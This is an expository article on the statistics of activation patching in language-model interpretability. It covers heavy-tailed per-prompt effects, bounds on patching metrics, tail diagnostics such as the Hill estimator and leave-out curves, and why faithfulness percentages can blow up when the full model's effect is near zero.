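# Heavy-tailed effects in activation patching and the statistics that can be trusted

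## Patching, per-prompt effects and the averages that papers report

Activation patching is a technique for finding out which internal parts of a neural network matter to its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a single part's activation (the vector of numbers it computes) with the same part's activation from a different input, and records how the output changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, call it the gold-standard causal test in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks.

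Each patching experiment yields one number for one input. Papers usually report the average of these numbers over hundreds or thousands of inputs and base their account of the network on it. An average summarises the numbers well when they are similar, but poorly when a few extreme inputs account for most of it.

### One experiment on one prompt

The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI). The text "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this well. The model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. The model has twelve layers between the input and the logits. Each layer contains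 twelve attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP, a block that transforms the information at each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated IOI sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

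A patching experiment needs a second prompt to take activations from. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, illustrate the usual choice with "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". It has the same grammar as the John and Mary sentence, but its three names are all different, so no single answer is correct. Researchers call the John and Mary sentence the clean prompt and this one the corrupted prompt.

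To measure the effect of patching head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), the researcher runs the model three times. In the clean run, the researcher uses the clean prompt and records the metric, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is 3.5. In the corrupted run, the researcher uses the corrupted prompt and saves the output of head 9.9. In the patched run, the researcher uses the clean prompt again, but replaces the output of head 9.9 with the saved one and lets all later layers recompute. Those layers then get information about Gary and Nora from this head, although the prompt is about John and Mary. Suppose the metric is now 2.7. The per-prompt effect is the patched metric minus the clean metric, 2.7 − 3.5 = −0.8.

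Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write this in general form. For a component *e*, a clean prompt *x* and a corrupted prompt *x′*, the effect is

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

where $M_e(x)$ is the activation of the component on prompt *x*, and *Y* is the output metric when the model runs on the prompt in the first slot with the activation in the second. The average effect is the expectation of this quantity over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of prompt pairs:

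$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[S(e, x, x')].$$

Researchers estimate $\mu_e$ by the mean over a finite sample because they cannot run the whole distribution. Since $\mu_e$ is defined over a particular distribution, the average effect of head 9.9 may change with different templates or another way of choosing the corrupted names, even if the model stays the same.

When the metric is the logit difference, a negative effect means that the component helps, because the model does worse when it is patched, and a positive effect means that it hinders. Wang and colleagues found both kinds using path patching, a narrower form of the experiment in which the replacement acts only along chosen routes through the network. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 along the direct route to the logits sharply lowered the average logit difference, while patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 sharply raised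 it.

Averaging over many prompts is meant to smooth away accidents of wording and leave the component's general contribution. For example, Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises its logit by about 1 relative to "Mary", where the total logit difference is about 3. Swapping the roles of the names and averaging over both versions cancels this bias. Subtracting the clean result from the patched one also removes a constant bias, but it doesn't remove peculiarities of a name that pass through the patched head.

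Some researchers patch in the opposite direction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, run the model on the corrupted prompt, restore one clean activation, and measure how much of the clean behaviour returns. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. A small effect on a prompt can therefore mean either that a component does nothing there or that other components can replace it.

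### The choice of metric and of replacement

The logit difference equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, and it has no upper or lower limit. Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on IOI, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John".

Probability difference subtracts probabilities directly. In the Greater-Than task, a typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". The metric is the total probability of the two-digit endings above 41 minus the total probability of the rest. It lies between −1 and 1, so no per-prompt effect in this metric can exceed 2 in size, however much the logits change.

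The third common metric, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens before and after the intervention. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Because the clean run's divergence from itself is zero, the per-prompt effect is never negative, so the metric does not distinguish helpful components from harmful ones.

Different metrics can give different results for the same patch. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI prompts by swapping one name for another, they found both of the heads that write against the right answer using the logit difference, but only one using the probability of the right answer. They recommend the logit difference, partly for this reason.

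The choice of replacement activation matters as much as the choice of output metric. Ablation replaces an activation to remove the information it carries, and the replacement may be zero, a mean, or a value from another prompt. The last of these, resample ablation, is activation patching with a corrupted prompt. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network use the average activation roughly as a constant. They instead used means, computed separately for each template over sentences with three unrelated names. Such a mean removes the information about which name appears but keeps the information that a name belongs there. It is also estimated from a small sample, about seven sentences per template by Miller and colleagues' count.

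Miller and colleagues show how much the choice of replacement can affect the result, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so resampling that connection has no effect. Setting it to zero removes the positions, which the model needs, so whether the connection matters depends on the replacement used.

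### Circuits and the cost of scoring them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components or connections that researchers think carries out a task. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, the degree to which the behaviour remains. The IOI circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's mean logit difference of 3.56, which gives the often-quoted 87%, though different formulas for the percentage can give different results.

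GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so patching each of them on a few hundred prompts takes little compute. But *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges between components in the same model. Patching every edge on each of the paper's 1,000 IOI sentences would take more than 32 million patched runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this with calculus. The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation measures how fast the metric changes as the activation moves a little. Multiplying that rate by the distance between the clean and the corrupted activation gives an estimate of the patching effect. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, with *M* for the metric, the estimate is

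$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \nabla_v M(x),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of *v*. Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair suffice for every edge at once.

The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly between the clean activation and the corrupted one. If the metric is flat at the clean prompt and steep further along, EAP gives an important edge a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues introduced a variant, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), that averages the gradients at *m* points between the corrupted prompt's token embeddings and the clean ones, instead of using a single gradient. They use *m* = 5. The change also makes KL divergence usable as a metric. Plain EAP fails with it because the divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, where its gradient is zero.

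Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared EAP scores with exact patching edge by edge on a small model that completes Python documentation, and found a weak fit, with an R² of 0.27. The most extreme EAP score in the comparison overestimated the true effect because the metric curved away from EAP's linear approximation. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the response of the layers downstream of the patched component, and propose a second-order correction for it. An extreme EAP score on some prompt may therefore reflect the approximation rather than the model.

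Exact patching also has a statistical drawback, because it takes so much compute that researchers are tempted to use fewer prompts. In *MIB*, a benchmark of circuit-finding methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) scored circuits by how far their behaviour was from the full model's across many circuit sizes. The best possible score was 0, and random circuits scored about 0.7. On IOI, exact edge patching scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. They suggest that exact patching may have done worse there partly because it was run on fewer examples, and partly because it tests edges only one at a time. EAP-IG had the best average score across the benchmark.

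### From effects to a circuit

The raw results can be arranged in a table with a row for each prompt pair and a column for each component. To identify a circuit, a typical study averages each column, ranks the components by their averages, and keeps those above a cut-off.

The details vary between papers. Syed and colleagues average the absolute EAP scores over prompt pairs, sort the edges and keep the top *k*. Hanna and colleagues also ignore the sign of an edge's score, but they build the circuit greedily, with 30 to 1,000 edges and sometimes up to 2,000, because this gave more faithful circuits than taking the top-scoring edges. In their IOI experiments, Zhang and Nanda average over 500 prompts and count a head as detected if its effect lies two standard deviations from the mean effect. That standard deviation measures the spread between heads, not how much any one head's effect varies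 across the 500 prompts.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ACDC algorithm, which has no separate ranking step. ACDC works backwards from the output, removes one edge at a time, and makes the removal permanent if the average KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold. On the Greater-Than task, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Each decision depends on an average over prompts and on the decisions before it.

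All these procedures reduce the column to its average. A head that lowers the logit difference by 0.3 on every prompt has the same average effect, −0.3, as a head that lowers it by 6 on one prompt in twenty and does nothing on the rest. The two heads get the same rank and are either both included in the circuit or both left out, even though the first contributes steadily and the second is a specialist, or perhaps its effect is an artefact of a few odd sentences. Because of the cut-off, a tiny difference between two averages can also determine which head is included in the circuit.

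Published results are mostly averages too. Wang and colleagues report the mean logit difference, the change in that mean when they patch each head, and a faithfulness figure that compares two means. The main results table of Mueller and colleagues has one number per method, model and task, with no error bars. Méloux and colleagues observe that circuit papers seldom report uncertainty. When papers do include error bars, they often show the standard error, which measures the precision of the mean rather than the spread across prompts. Papers rarely report how widely a component's effects vary, how large the largest effect was, or whether the component would keep its rank if a few prompts were removed.

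There are exceptions. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use the bootstrap to identify edges with consistent scores, recomputing the scores on samples drawn with replacement from the data. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a circuit for each prompt instead of averaging, using a method that needs no patching. Their IOI circuits fall into clusters, and in GPT-2 small the clusters depend heavily on the order of the names. This is some reason to suspect that an average over IOI prompts mixes different mechanisms, but it does not show that extreme prompts dominate the average.

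Whether averages of per-prompt effects can be trusted depends partly on whether the effects are heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more frequent than under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. If they are, it also depends on whether papers use enough prompts, since a large enough sample makes the average reliable for many heavy-tailed distributions. Even an unreliable average might leave the ranking of components intact, so we also need to check whether other statistics, such as the median, would change the circuits that papers report.

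## What a heavy tail is and how to recognise one in a finite sample

The tail of a distribution is the region far from its centre, and it is heavy if the probability falls slowly there. Under a normal distribution, a value at least ten standard deviations above the mean is over 10¹⁶ times rarer than one at least five above. Under an exponential distribution with mean 1, a value above 10 is only about 150 times rarer than a value above 5. Under a power law, a value above 10 may be only eight times rarer than a value above 5, in which case a value above 2,000 is also eight times rarer than a value above 1,000.

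### Tail classes and the tail index

A sub-Gaussian distribution has tails that fall at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. For a variable *X* with mean μ, this means that there is a scale *s* such that

$$P(|X-\mu|>t) \le 2e^{-t^2/(2s^2)} \quad \text{for every } t>0.$$

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) uses a version that ties the scale to the standard deviation σ. It requires the *p*-th root of the average of $|X-\mu|^p$ to be at most a constant times $\sqrt{p}\,\sigma$, for every *p* ≥ 2. High powers magnify extreme values, so the condition limits how extreme those values can be relative to σ.

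Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, draw the line at the exponential distribution. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than every exponential, however slowly that exponential decays:

$$\limsup_{x\to\infty} \frac{P(X>x)}{e^{-\lambda x}} = \infty \quad \text{for every } \lambda>0.$$

Some fields reserve the term "heavy-tailed" for a particular distribution or for distributions with infinite variance. Comparing the tails with those of a normal distribution is more useful for data analysis, and a distribution can be heavy-tailed in this looser sense without meeting either strict definition.

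Power laws are the best-known strictly heavy tails. Above some minimum value,

$$P(X>x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-a},$$

where *a* is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, use the exponent of the density instead, which equals *a* + 1.) The index determines which moments exist, because the average of $X^p$ is

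$$\mathbb{E}[X^p] = a\,x_{\min}^{a}\int_{x_{\min}}^{\infty} x^{\,p-a-1}\,dx,$$

and this integral is finite only if *p* < *a*. The mean needs *a* > 1, the variance *a* > 2 and the kurtosis, which uses fourth powers, *a* > 4.

| Tail index | Mean | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* ≤ 1 | infinite | undefined | undefined |
| 1 < *a* ≤ 2 | finite | infinite | undefined |
| 2 < *a* ≤ 4 | finite | finite | infinite |
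| *a* > 4 | finite | finite | finite |

A tail can be heavy in the strict sense without being a power law. A log-normal variable, whose logarithm is normally distributed, has a heavier tail than any exponential, yet all its moments are finite.

### What people mistake for a heavy tail

Large variance reflects the scale of the effects, not the shape of their distribution. Multiplying every effect by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred but leaves the tail index and the kurtosis unchanged.

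Skewness is asymmetry, which is a separate property from tail heaviness. An exponential distribution is strongly skewed but not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, while Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom is symmetric and has power-law tails with index 5.

A mixture of subpopulations is harder to distinguish from a power-law tail. The specialist head from earlier has an effect of −6 on one prompt in twenty. Its standard deviation is about 1.3, so 5% of prompts lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, where a normal distribution would put almost none. This is a heavy tail in the looser sense, but more data will never produce an effect of magnitude 12. In a power law, the largest effect keeps growing with the sample size, roughly as $n^{1/a}$. The shape of the distribution cannot show whether the second group of prompts reflects a different mechanism.

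Data errors can also look like a heavy tail. If a name splits into two tokens and the code reads the score of the wrong one, the measured effect may be very large, but it does not belong to the distribution the researcher meant to sample. The size of an effect is not enough to tell whether it comes from a bug or from the model, so someone has to check the prompt that produced it.

### Limits on patching effects

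The model's architecture limits the size of logit differences, whereas probability differences are limited by definition. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) explain in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that virtually all widely used language models normalise the last hidden state before computing the logits. The normalised vector $\hat{x}$ has *d* entries and a length of $\sqrt{d}$, or very slightly less because of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned weight from the vector γ, adds a learned bias β in many architectures, and takes the dot product with a vector $w_t$ to get the logit for each token *t*.

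The limit on the logit difference follows in a few steps. For "Mary" against "John" the logit difference is

$$Y = (w_{\text{Mary}}-w_{\text{John}})\cdot(\gamma\odot\hat{x}+\beta),$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Patching changes $\hat{x}$ to some other normalised vector $\hat{x}'$ but leaves the weights and the two tokens alone. The bias term therefore cancels in the per-prompt effect *S*:

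$$S = v\cdot(\hat{x}'-\hat{x}), \qquad v=\gamma\odot(w_{\text{Mary}}-w_{\text{John}}).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this product is at most the length of *v* times the length of $\hat{x}'-\hat{x}$. Two vectors of length $\sqrt{d}$ are at most $2\sqrt{d}$ apart, so

$$|S| \le 2\sqrt{d}\,\lVert v\rVert.$$

In GPT-2 small, *d* is 768. If *v* had length 3, the limit would be about 166 logits, compared with the model's average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI. An effect could reach the limit only if the hidden state pointed exactly in the direction of *v* in one run and in the opposite direction in the other.

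KL divergence has no such simple cap. It averages the log ratio of each token's clean probability to its patched probability, which grows without limit as the patched probability approaches zero. It is still finite for a given model, because if no logit in the vocabulary moves by more than *c*, no log ratio exceeds 2*c*, and neither does their average. But *c* now depends on tens of thousands of tokens instead of two. *Learning to Infer* (2026) gives another bound, $e^{2c}(1-p_{\max})$, where $p_{\max}$ is the clean probability of the likeliest token. With *c* = 1 and a model that is 99% sure of its answer, this bound is 0.07, while the first is 2. Prompts on which the model is nearly certain therefore contribute little unless the patch moves the logits a long way.

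The same patches may also look heavier-tailed in KL divergence than in logits. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the logit change, and squaring a power-law variable halves its tail index. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a related pattern, in which a steady, straight-line change to the final-layer activations produced a step-like KL curve that was flat at first and then steep.

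Ordinary patching effects have a finite range, so their variance is also finite. Effects divided by a quantity that can come close to zero, such as some faithfulness percentages, are an exception. By Hoeffding's lemma, a finite range also makes the effects sub-Gaussian, with *s* equal to half the range. But half the range may be far larger than the standard deviation, and then the sub-Gaussian guarantee is of little use.

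Suppose effect sizes follow a power law with index 1.5 from 0.1 upwards, cut off at 166. The largest effect in a sample of 500 prompts would typically be about 6, and the sample would need nearly 70,000 prompts for its largest effect to typically come near the cap. At any sample size in use, these data would look like data with infinite variance.

In an even simpler case, a head lowers the logit difference by 6 on one prompt in 500 and has no effect on the rest. Its true average effect is −0.012, but about 37% of samples of 500 prompts include none that it affects and give an average of exactly zero. Lugosi and Mendelson use two-valued distributions of this kind to prove a limit on how accurate any estimator of the mean can be.

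Probability differences have the tightest range of the three metrics, but a few prompts can dominate their average too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. If most prompts are far from the steep part of the logit-to-probability curve, the few near it account for most of the average effect, even though the component adds the same amount to the logit every time. It is therefore more useful to check whether a few prompts dominate at the sample sizes researchers use than whether the variance is infinite.

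### Five diagnostics on one sample

Consider 20 made-up per-prompt effects of one attention head, in logits:

−6.0, −2.4, −1.2, −0.8, −0.6, −0.5, −0.5, −0.4, −0.4, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0.0, +0.2, +0.3.

The mean is −0.70 and the median −0.30. Only four of the 20 effects are larger in size than the mean.

**The largest value's share of the sum** is the quickest check:

$$R = \frac{\max_i |S_i|}{\sum_i |S_i|}.$$

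The largest absolute effect here is 6.0 out of a total of 15.0, a share of 40%. In a normal sample of 20 centred on zero, the share would be about 14%. It is computed from absolute values because positive and negative effects can cancel, and a sum near zero would make any share look huge. The share has to be compared with its value in a normal sample of the same size, since it shrinks as prompts are added whenever the mean is finite. It also misses cases where five prompts, rather than one, account for most of the average.

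**Excess kurtosis** compares fourth powers of the deviations from the mean $\bar S$ with their squares:

$$g = \frac{\frac1n\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2\right)^2}-3.$$

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and 9.5 for this sample. A single point can determine it. Here, the effect of −6.0 contributes almost 99% of the sum of fourth powers, and without that effect the excess kurtosis drops to 5.0. Excess kurtosis also cannot exceed roughly *n* − 5 in a sample of *n* effects. A sample of 20 therefore cannot have a value above about 15, even if it comes from a power law whose kurtosis is infinite, so values from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

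**A log-log tail plot** shows, for each size *x*, the fraction of effects at least that large, with both axes logarithmic. A power law gives a straight line with slope −*a*. In the sample, 5 of 20 effects have a size of at least 0.6 and 1 of 20 has a size of at least 6.0, so the fraction falls by a factor of 5 while the size grows by a factor of 10, giving a slope of −0.70. But many other distributions also look straight over a short range. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 points each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight. Fitting a line can also give the wrong index. With 10,000 points from a power law of index 1.5, a least-squares line through a log-log histogram gave an index of 0.39. A line through the cumulative fractions, which this plot uses, came much closer.

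**The Hill estimator** avoids fitting a line. Sort the sizes from largest to smallest as $x_{(1)}, x_{(2)}, \dots$, choose a number *k* of extreme values, and compute

$$\frac{1}{\hat a} = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}}.$$

With *k* = 3, the three largest sizes are 7.5, 3 and 1.5 times the fourth. Their logarithms, taken as ratios to the fourth, are 2.01, 1.10 and 0.41, which average 1.17 and give an estimated index of 0.85. The estimate stays between 0.85 and 0.90 for every *k* from 2 to 5, and researchers often take such a plateau as a sign that the estimate is right. But an index below 1 would mean that the head has no finite average effect, which is impossible because logit differences are limited.

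The estimator assumes a power law and returns an index even when the data don't follow one. A log-normal distribution with median 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2 on the log scale would also produce a largest value of 6 or more in about one in eight samples of 20 values. The estimate also depends on *k*. A small *k* leaves few points and makes the estimate noisy, while a large one includes values from the body of the distribution and biases it. *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011) concludes that no single choice of *k* is optimal for a given data set and that the standard bootstrap fails to capture the bias. *How to Make a Hill Plot* (Drees, de Haan and Resnick, 2000) found that the usual plot of the estimate against *k* is less informative than an alternative unless the data come from an exact power law.

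**The leave-out curve** drops the tail model altogether. The researcher removes the most extreme effect, recomputes the statistic, removes the next, and so on.

| Effects removed | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| 2 | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| 3 | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| 5 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

One prompt accounts for 40% of the mean, and two account for more than half. Removing the most negative value from any sample raises the mean, but in a normal sample with the same mean and standard deviation, the first removal would typically move it only from −0.70 to about −0.57. The median hardly moves at first, but it measures the typical effect, so its stability does not make it a better estimate of the average.

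Economists have used this kind of check on published studies. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, found that a single household out of 16,500 determined the sign of the estimated effect of microcredit on profits in a Mexican trial. For a simple mean, the points whose removal changes the result most are the largest or smallest values. For a more complicated statistic, they may be other points, and trying every combination is impractical because there are about a billion ways to remove 4 points from 400. Broderick and colleagues instead compute how fast the result changes as they reduce each point's weight, remove the points with the greatest influence, and rerun the analysis once. The rerun proves that the result can change by at least that much, though removing a different set of points might change it more.

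A steep leave-out curve does not prove that the tail is heavy. Broderick and colleagues show that a result can be fragile without outliers if the effect is small relative to the noise. Take 10,000 normally distributed effects with a mean of 0.025 standard deviations. The mean is 2.5 standard errors above zero, which most papers would report as significant. Yet removing the top 1% of effects lowers the mean by about 0.027 standard deviations and makes it negative. Analysts should therefore compare the leave-out curve with that of a normal sample, as in the example of the 20 effects, before attributing its steepness to a heavy tail.

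### Why a few hundred prompts cannot pin down a tail index

Only the extreme values carry information about the tail, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of prompts. The standard error of the Hill estimator is about $a/\sqrt{k}$, where *a* is the tail index and *k* is the number of extreme values used. Suppose the true index is 2.5 and the researcher uses the largest tenth of the effects. With the 500 IOI prompts that Zhang and Nanda use, *k* is 50 and a 95% interval runs from about 1.8 to 3.2, so the variance could be finite or infinite. Their factual-recall experiments use 145 prompt pairs, which give about 14 tail values and an interval from 1.2 to 3.8. *A Implies B* (2024), a circuit study of logical reasoning, runs its patching experiments on 60 samples by default. Six tail values would give an interval from 0.5 to 4.5, so even the mean might be infinite. Narrowing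 the interval to ±0.25 would take nearly 4,000 prompts.

These intervals understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the top tenth followed an exact power law. Usually the researcher must also estimate where the power law begins. In a deliberately difficult test, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations beyond that point to locate it well, which means about 10,000 prompts if the tail is a tenth of the data. With 100 observations or fewer, their goodness-of-fit test could not reject a power law even for log-normal or exponential data.

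Larger samples do not always help. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* simulates a family of distributions with infinite variance. When the true tail index was just below 2, the Hill estimator and log-log plots overestimated it even with 10,000 points, by enough to make the variance look finite. *Monte Carlo-based tail exponent estimator* (2012) tested the Hill estimator on samples of 1,000 to 1,000,000 points and found settings in which it was useless even at 100,000.

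Patching effects also have an upper limit, so a power law can describe them only over some middle range, and the estimated index depends on which part of that range the sample covers. With enough prompts, the log-log plot must bend downwards towards the limit. A researcher with 500 prompts can, however, calculate exactly how much of the sample mean comes from the five most extreme effects, without assuming anything about more extreme ones.

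## Faithfulness percentages and small denominators

A faithfulness percentage is one patching effect divided by another. Patching effects in logits are bounded, but their ratio can grow without limit as the denominator approaches zero, so normalising can create extreme values that are not present in the effects themselves.

### Dividing before or after averaging

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, start from the full model's effect on a prompt pair,

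$$Q_G = M_G(x) - M_G(x'),$$

where $M_G$ is the output metric, *x* the clean prompt and *x′* the corrupted one. The circuit's effect, $Q_C$, is the same difference when every connection outside the circuit keeps its activation from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness Φ and unfaithfulness *U* are then

$$\Phi = \frac{Q_C}{Q_G}, \qquad U = |1-\Phi| = \frac{|Q_C-Q_G|}{|Q_G|}.$$

A perfect circuit has Φ = 1 and *U* = 0. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit outperforms the full model and fall below 0 if it does worse than the corrupted baseline (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*). Wang and colleagues' 87% for the IOI circuit comes from a simpler formula, which divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's and uses no baseline.

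Over a set of prompts, researchers can average the effects and divide once, or divide on every prompt and average the percentages. Suppose a circuit has these effects on three prompts, in logits:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 900% | 0.8 |
| Average | 2.7 | 2.7 | 360% | 0.53 |

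The average of the percentages is 360%, but the ratio of the averages is exactly 100%. The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the percentages, with weights proportional to the full model's effect, so Prompt 3 gets a weight of about 1% instead of a third. But 100% also makes the circuit look more faithful than it is, because its shortfalls on two prompts cancel its overshoot on the other.

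*The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, chooses its circuits by their average faithfulness percentage across prompts. The search starts with the 100 top-scoring edges, adds 20 at a time, and stops once the average lies between 99% and 101%. One prompt at 10,000% in a set of 500 would shift that average by 20 percentage points, ten times the width of the target range.

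### Why the ratio has a tail index of 1

Write *N* for the circuit's effect on a random prompt, *D* for the full model's effect, and *f* for the probability density of *D*. The ratio exceeds *t* in size exactly when |*D*| is less than |*N*|/*t*. For large *t*, this is a narrow interval around zero with a width of 2|*N*|/*t*, and the density is almost constant across it, at *f*(0). Multiplying the width by the density, and averaging over the values that *N* takes when *D* is near zero, gives

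$$P\left(\left|\frac{N}{D}\right|>t\right) \approx \frac{2f(0)\,\mathbb{E}\big[|N| \,\big|\, D=0\big]}{t}.$$

Doubling *t* halves the probability, so the tail is a power law with index 1 and the ratio has no mean. Ratios between 10 and 20 add as much to the average size as ratios between 20 and 40, or between 40 and 80, and so on without end. This happens even if *N* and *D* have light tails, as long as *D* has some density at zero and the circuit's effect does not vanish along with the model's.

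Suppose *D* is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and *N* always has size 1. The density at zero is 0.0044, so about 9 prompts in 10,000 have a ratio above 1,000%, and about 9 in 100,000 have one above 10,000%. Most samples of 500 prompts contain neither, but about one in 23 contains a prompt above 10,000%, which shifts the average by at least 20 points. Two researchers who draw separate samples could get quite different averages for the same circuit.

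IOI is probably somewhat worse than this example. A normal distribution that matches GPT-2 small's mean logit difference (3.56) and success rate (99.3%) has a standard deviation of about 1.45 and a density at zero of about 0.013, three times the density in the example.

Averaging faithfulness percentages over more prompts may not make the estimate more precise. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, describes the extreme case where the numerator and denominator are independent and normal with mean zero. Their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, and the average of any number of Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single value.

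Filtering removes the problem if it keeps *D* a fixed minimum distance from zero. In the example, dropping prompts with *D* below 0.5 removes 0.6% of them and caps the ratio at 200%. Keeping only prompts the model answers correctly is not enough, because a correct answer can have a logit difference of 0.01. That filter removes the negative half of the narrow interval around zero, which halves the probability of an extreme ratio but leaves the tail index at 1. If the density of *D* falls linearly to zero as *D* approaches zero, the index rises to 2, so the ratio has a mean but its variance is still infinite.

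Here too, the power law holds only over a limited range, because a finite set of prompts has no density and its largest ratio is finite unless some denominator is exactly zero.

### Extreme percentages on IOI

Miller and colleagues found these extremes when they re-evaluated the IOI circuit in 2024. They averaged the per-prompt percentages, instead of dividing the averages as Wang and colleagues had, and got substantially higher scores. Several prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, too high to fit on their plots.

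The middle half of the scores also varied widely, with an interquartile range of up to 50%. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They argued that a good circuit's faithfulness should vary little across prompts. Otherwise, a good average may partly come from very high scores balancing very low ones.

### Selective contribution scaling

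Wu and colleagues reply that the extreme scores come mostly from the way faithfulness is normalised, not from defective circuits. They first checked whether the extremes arise because a single circuit, built from average scores, fits some prompts worse than others. To test this, they used their own edge-scoring method, CEAP, to find a separate circuit for each prompt, but unfaithfulness still varied greatly.

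The main example is subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. A clean prompt such as "The teachers from the towns" needs a plural verb, and the corrupted prompt replaces "teachers" with "teacher". The metric is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular verbs. With circuits of about 826 edges, unfaithfulness was low on most prompts but reached 20 on one. On that prompt, it was only 0.267 with 31 edges, then rose to about 80 at a larger circuit size. A small circuit can match the model on a single prompt by chance, and adding edges can make the match worse.

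The metric's denominator is the full model's effect. Two probability differences can be at most 2 apart, so an unfaithfulness of 80 requires that effect to be at most 0.025.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern across prompts, with the worst unfaithfulness where the full model's effect was near zero. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because dividing any unrelated quantity by the model's effect would produce it. The more informative unnormalised gap, $|Q_C-Q_G|$, tended to be smaller on prompts where the model's effect was small, so the circuits with the worst scores were not the ones furthest from the model's output.

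Greater-Than was an exception. The gap there first rose with the model's effect and then fell, and Wu and colleagues restricted this check to the lower 70% of each template's range of effects. Many of the other correlations were not statistically significant, often because the circuits were already faithful on nearly every prompt.

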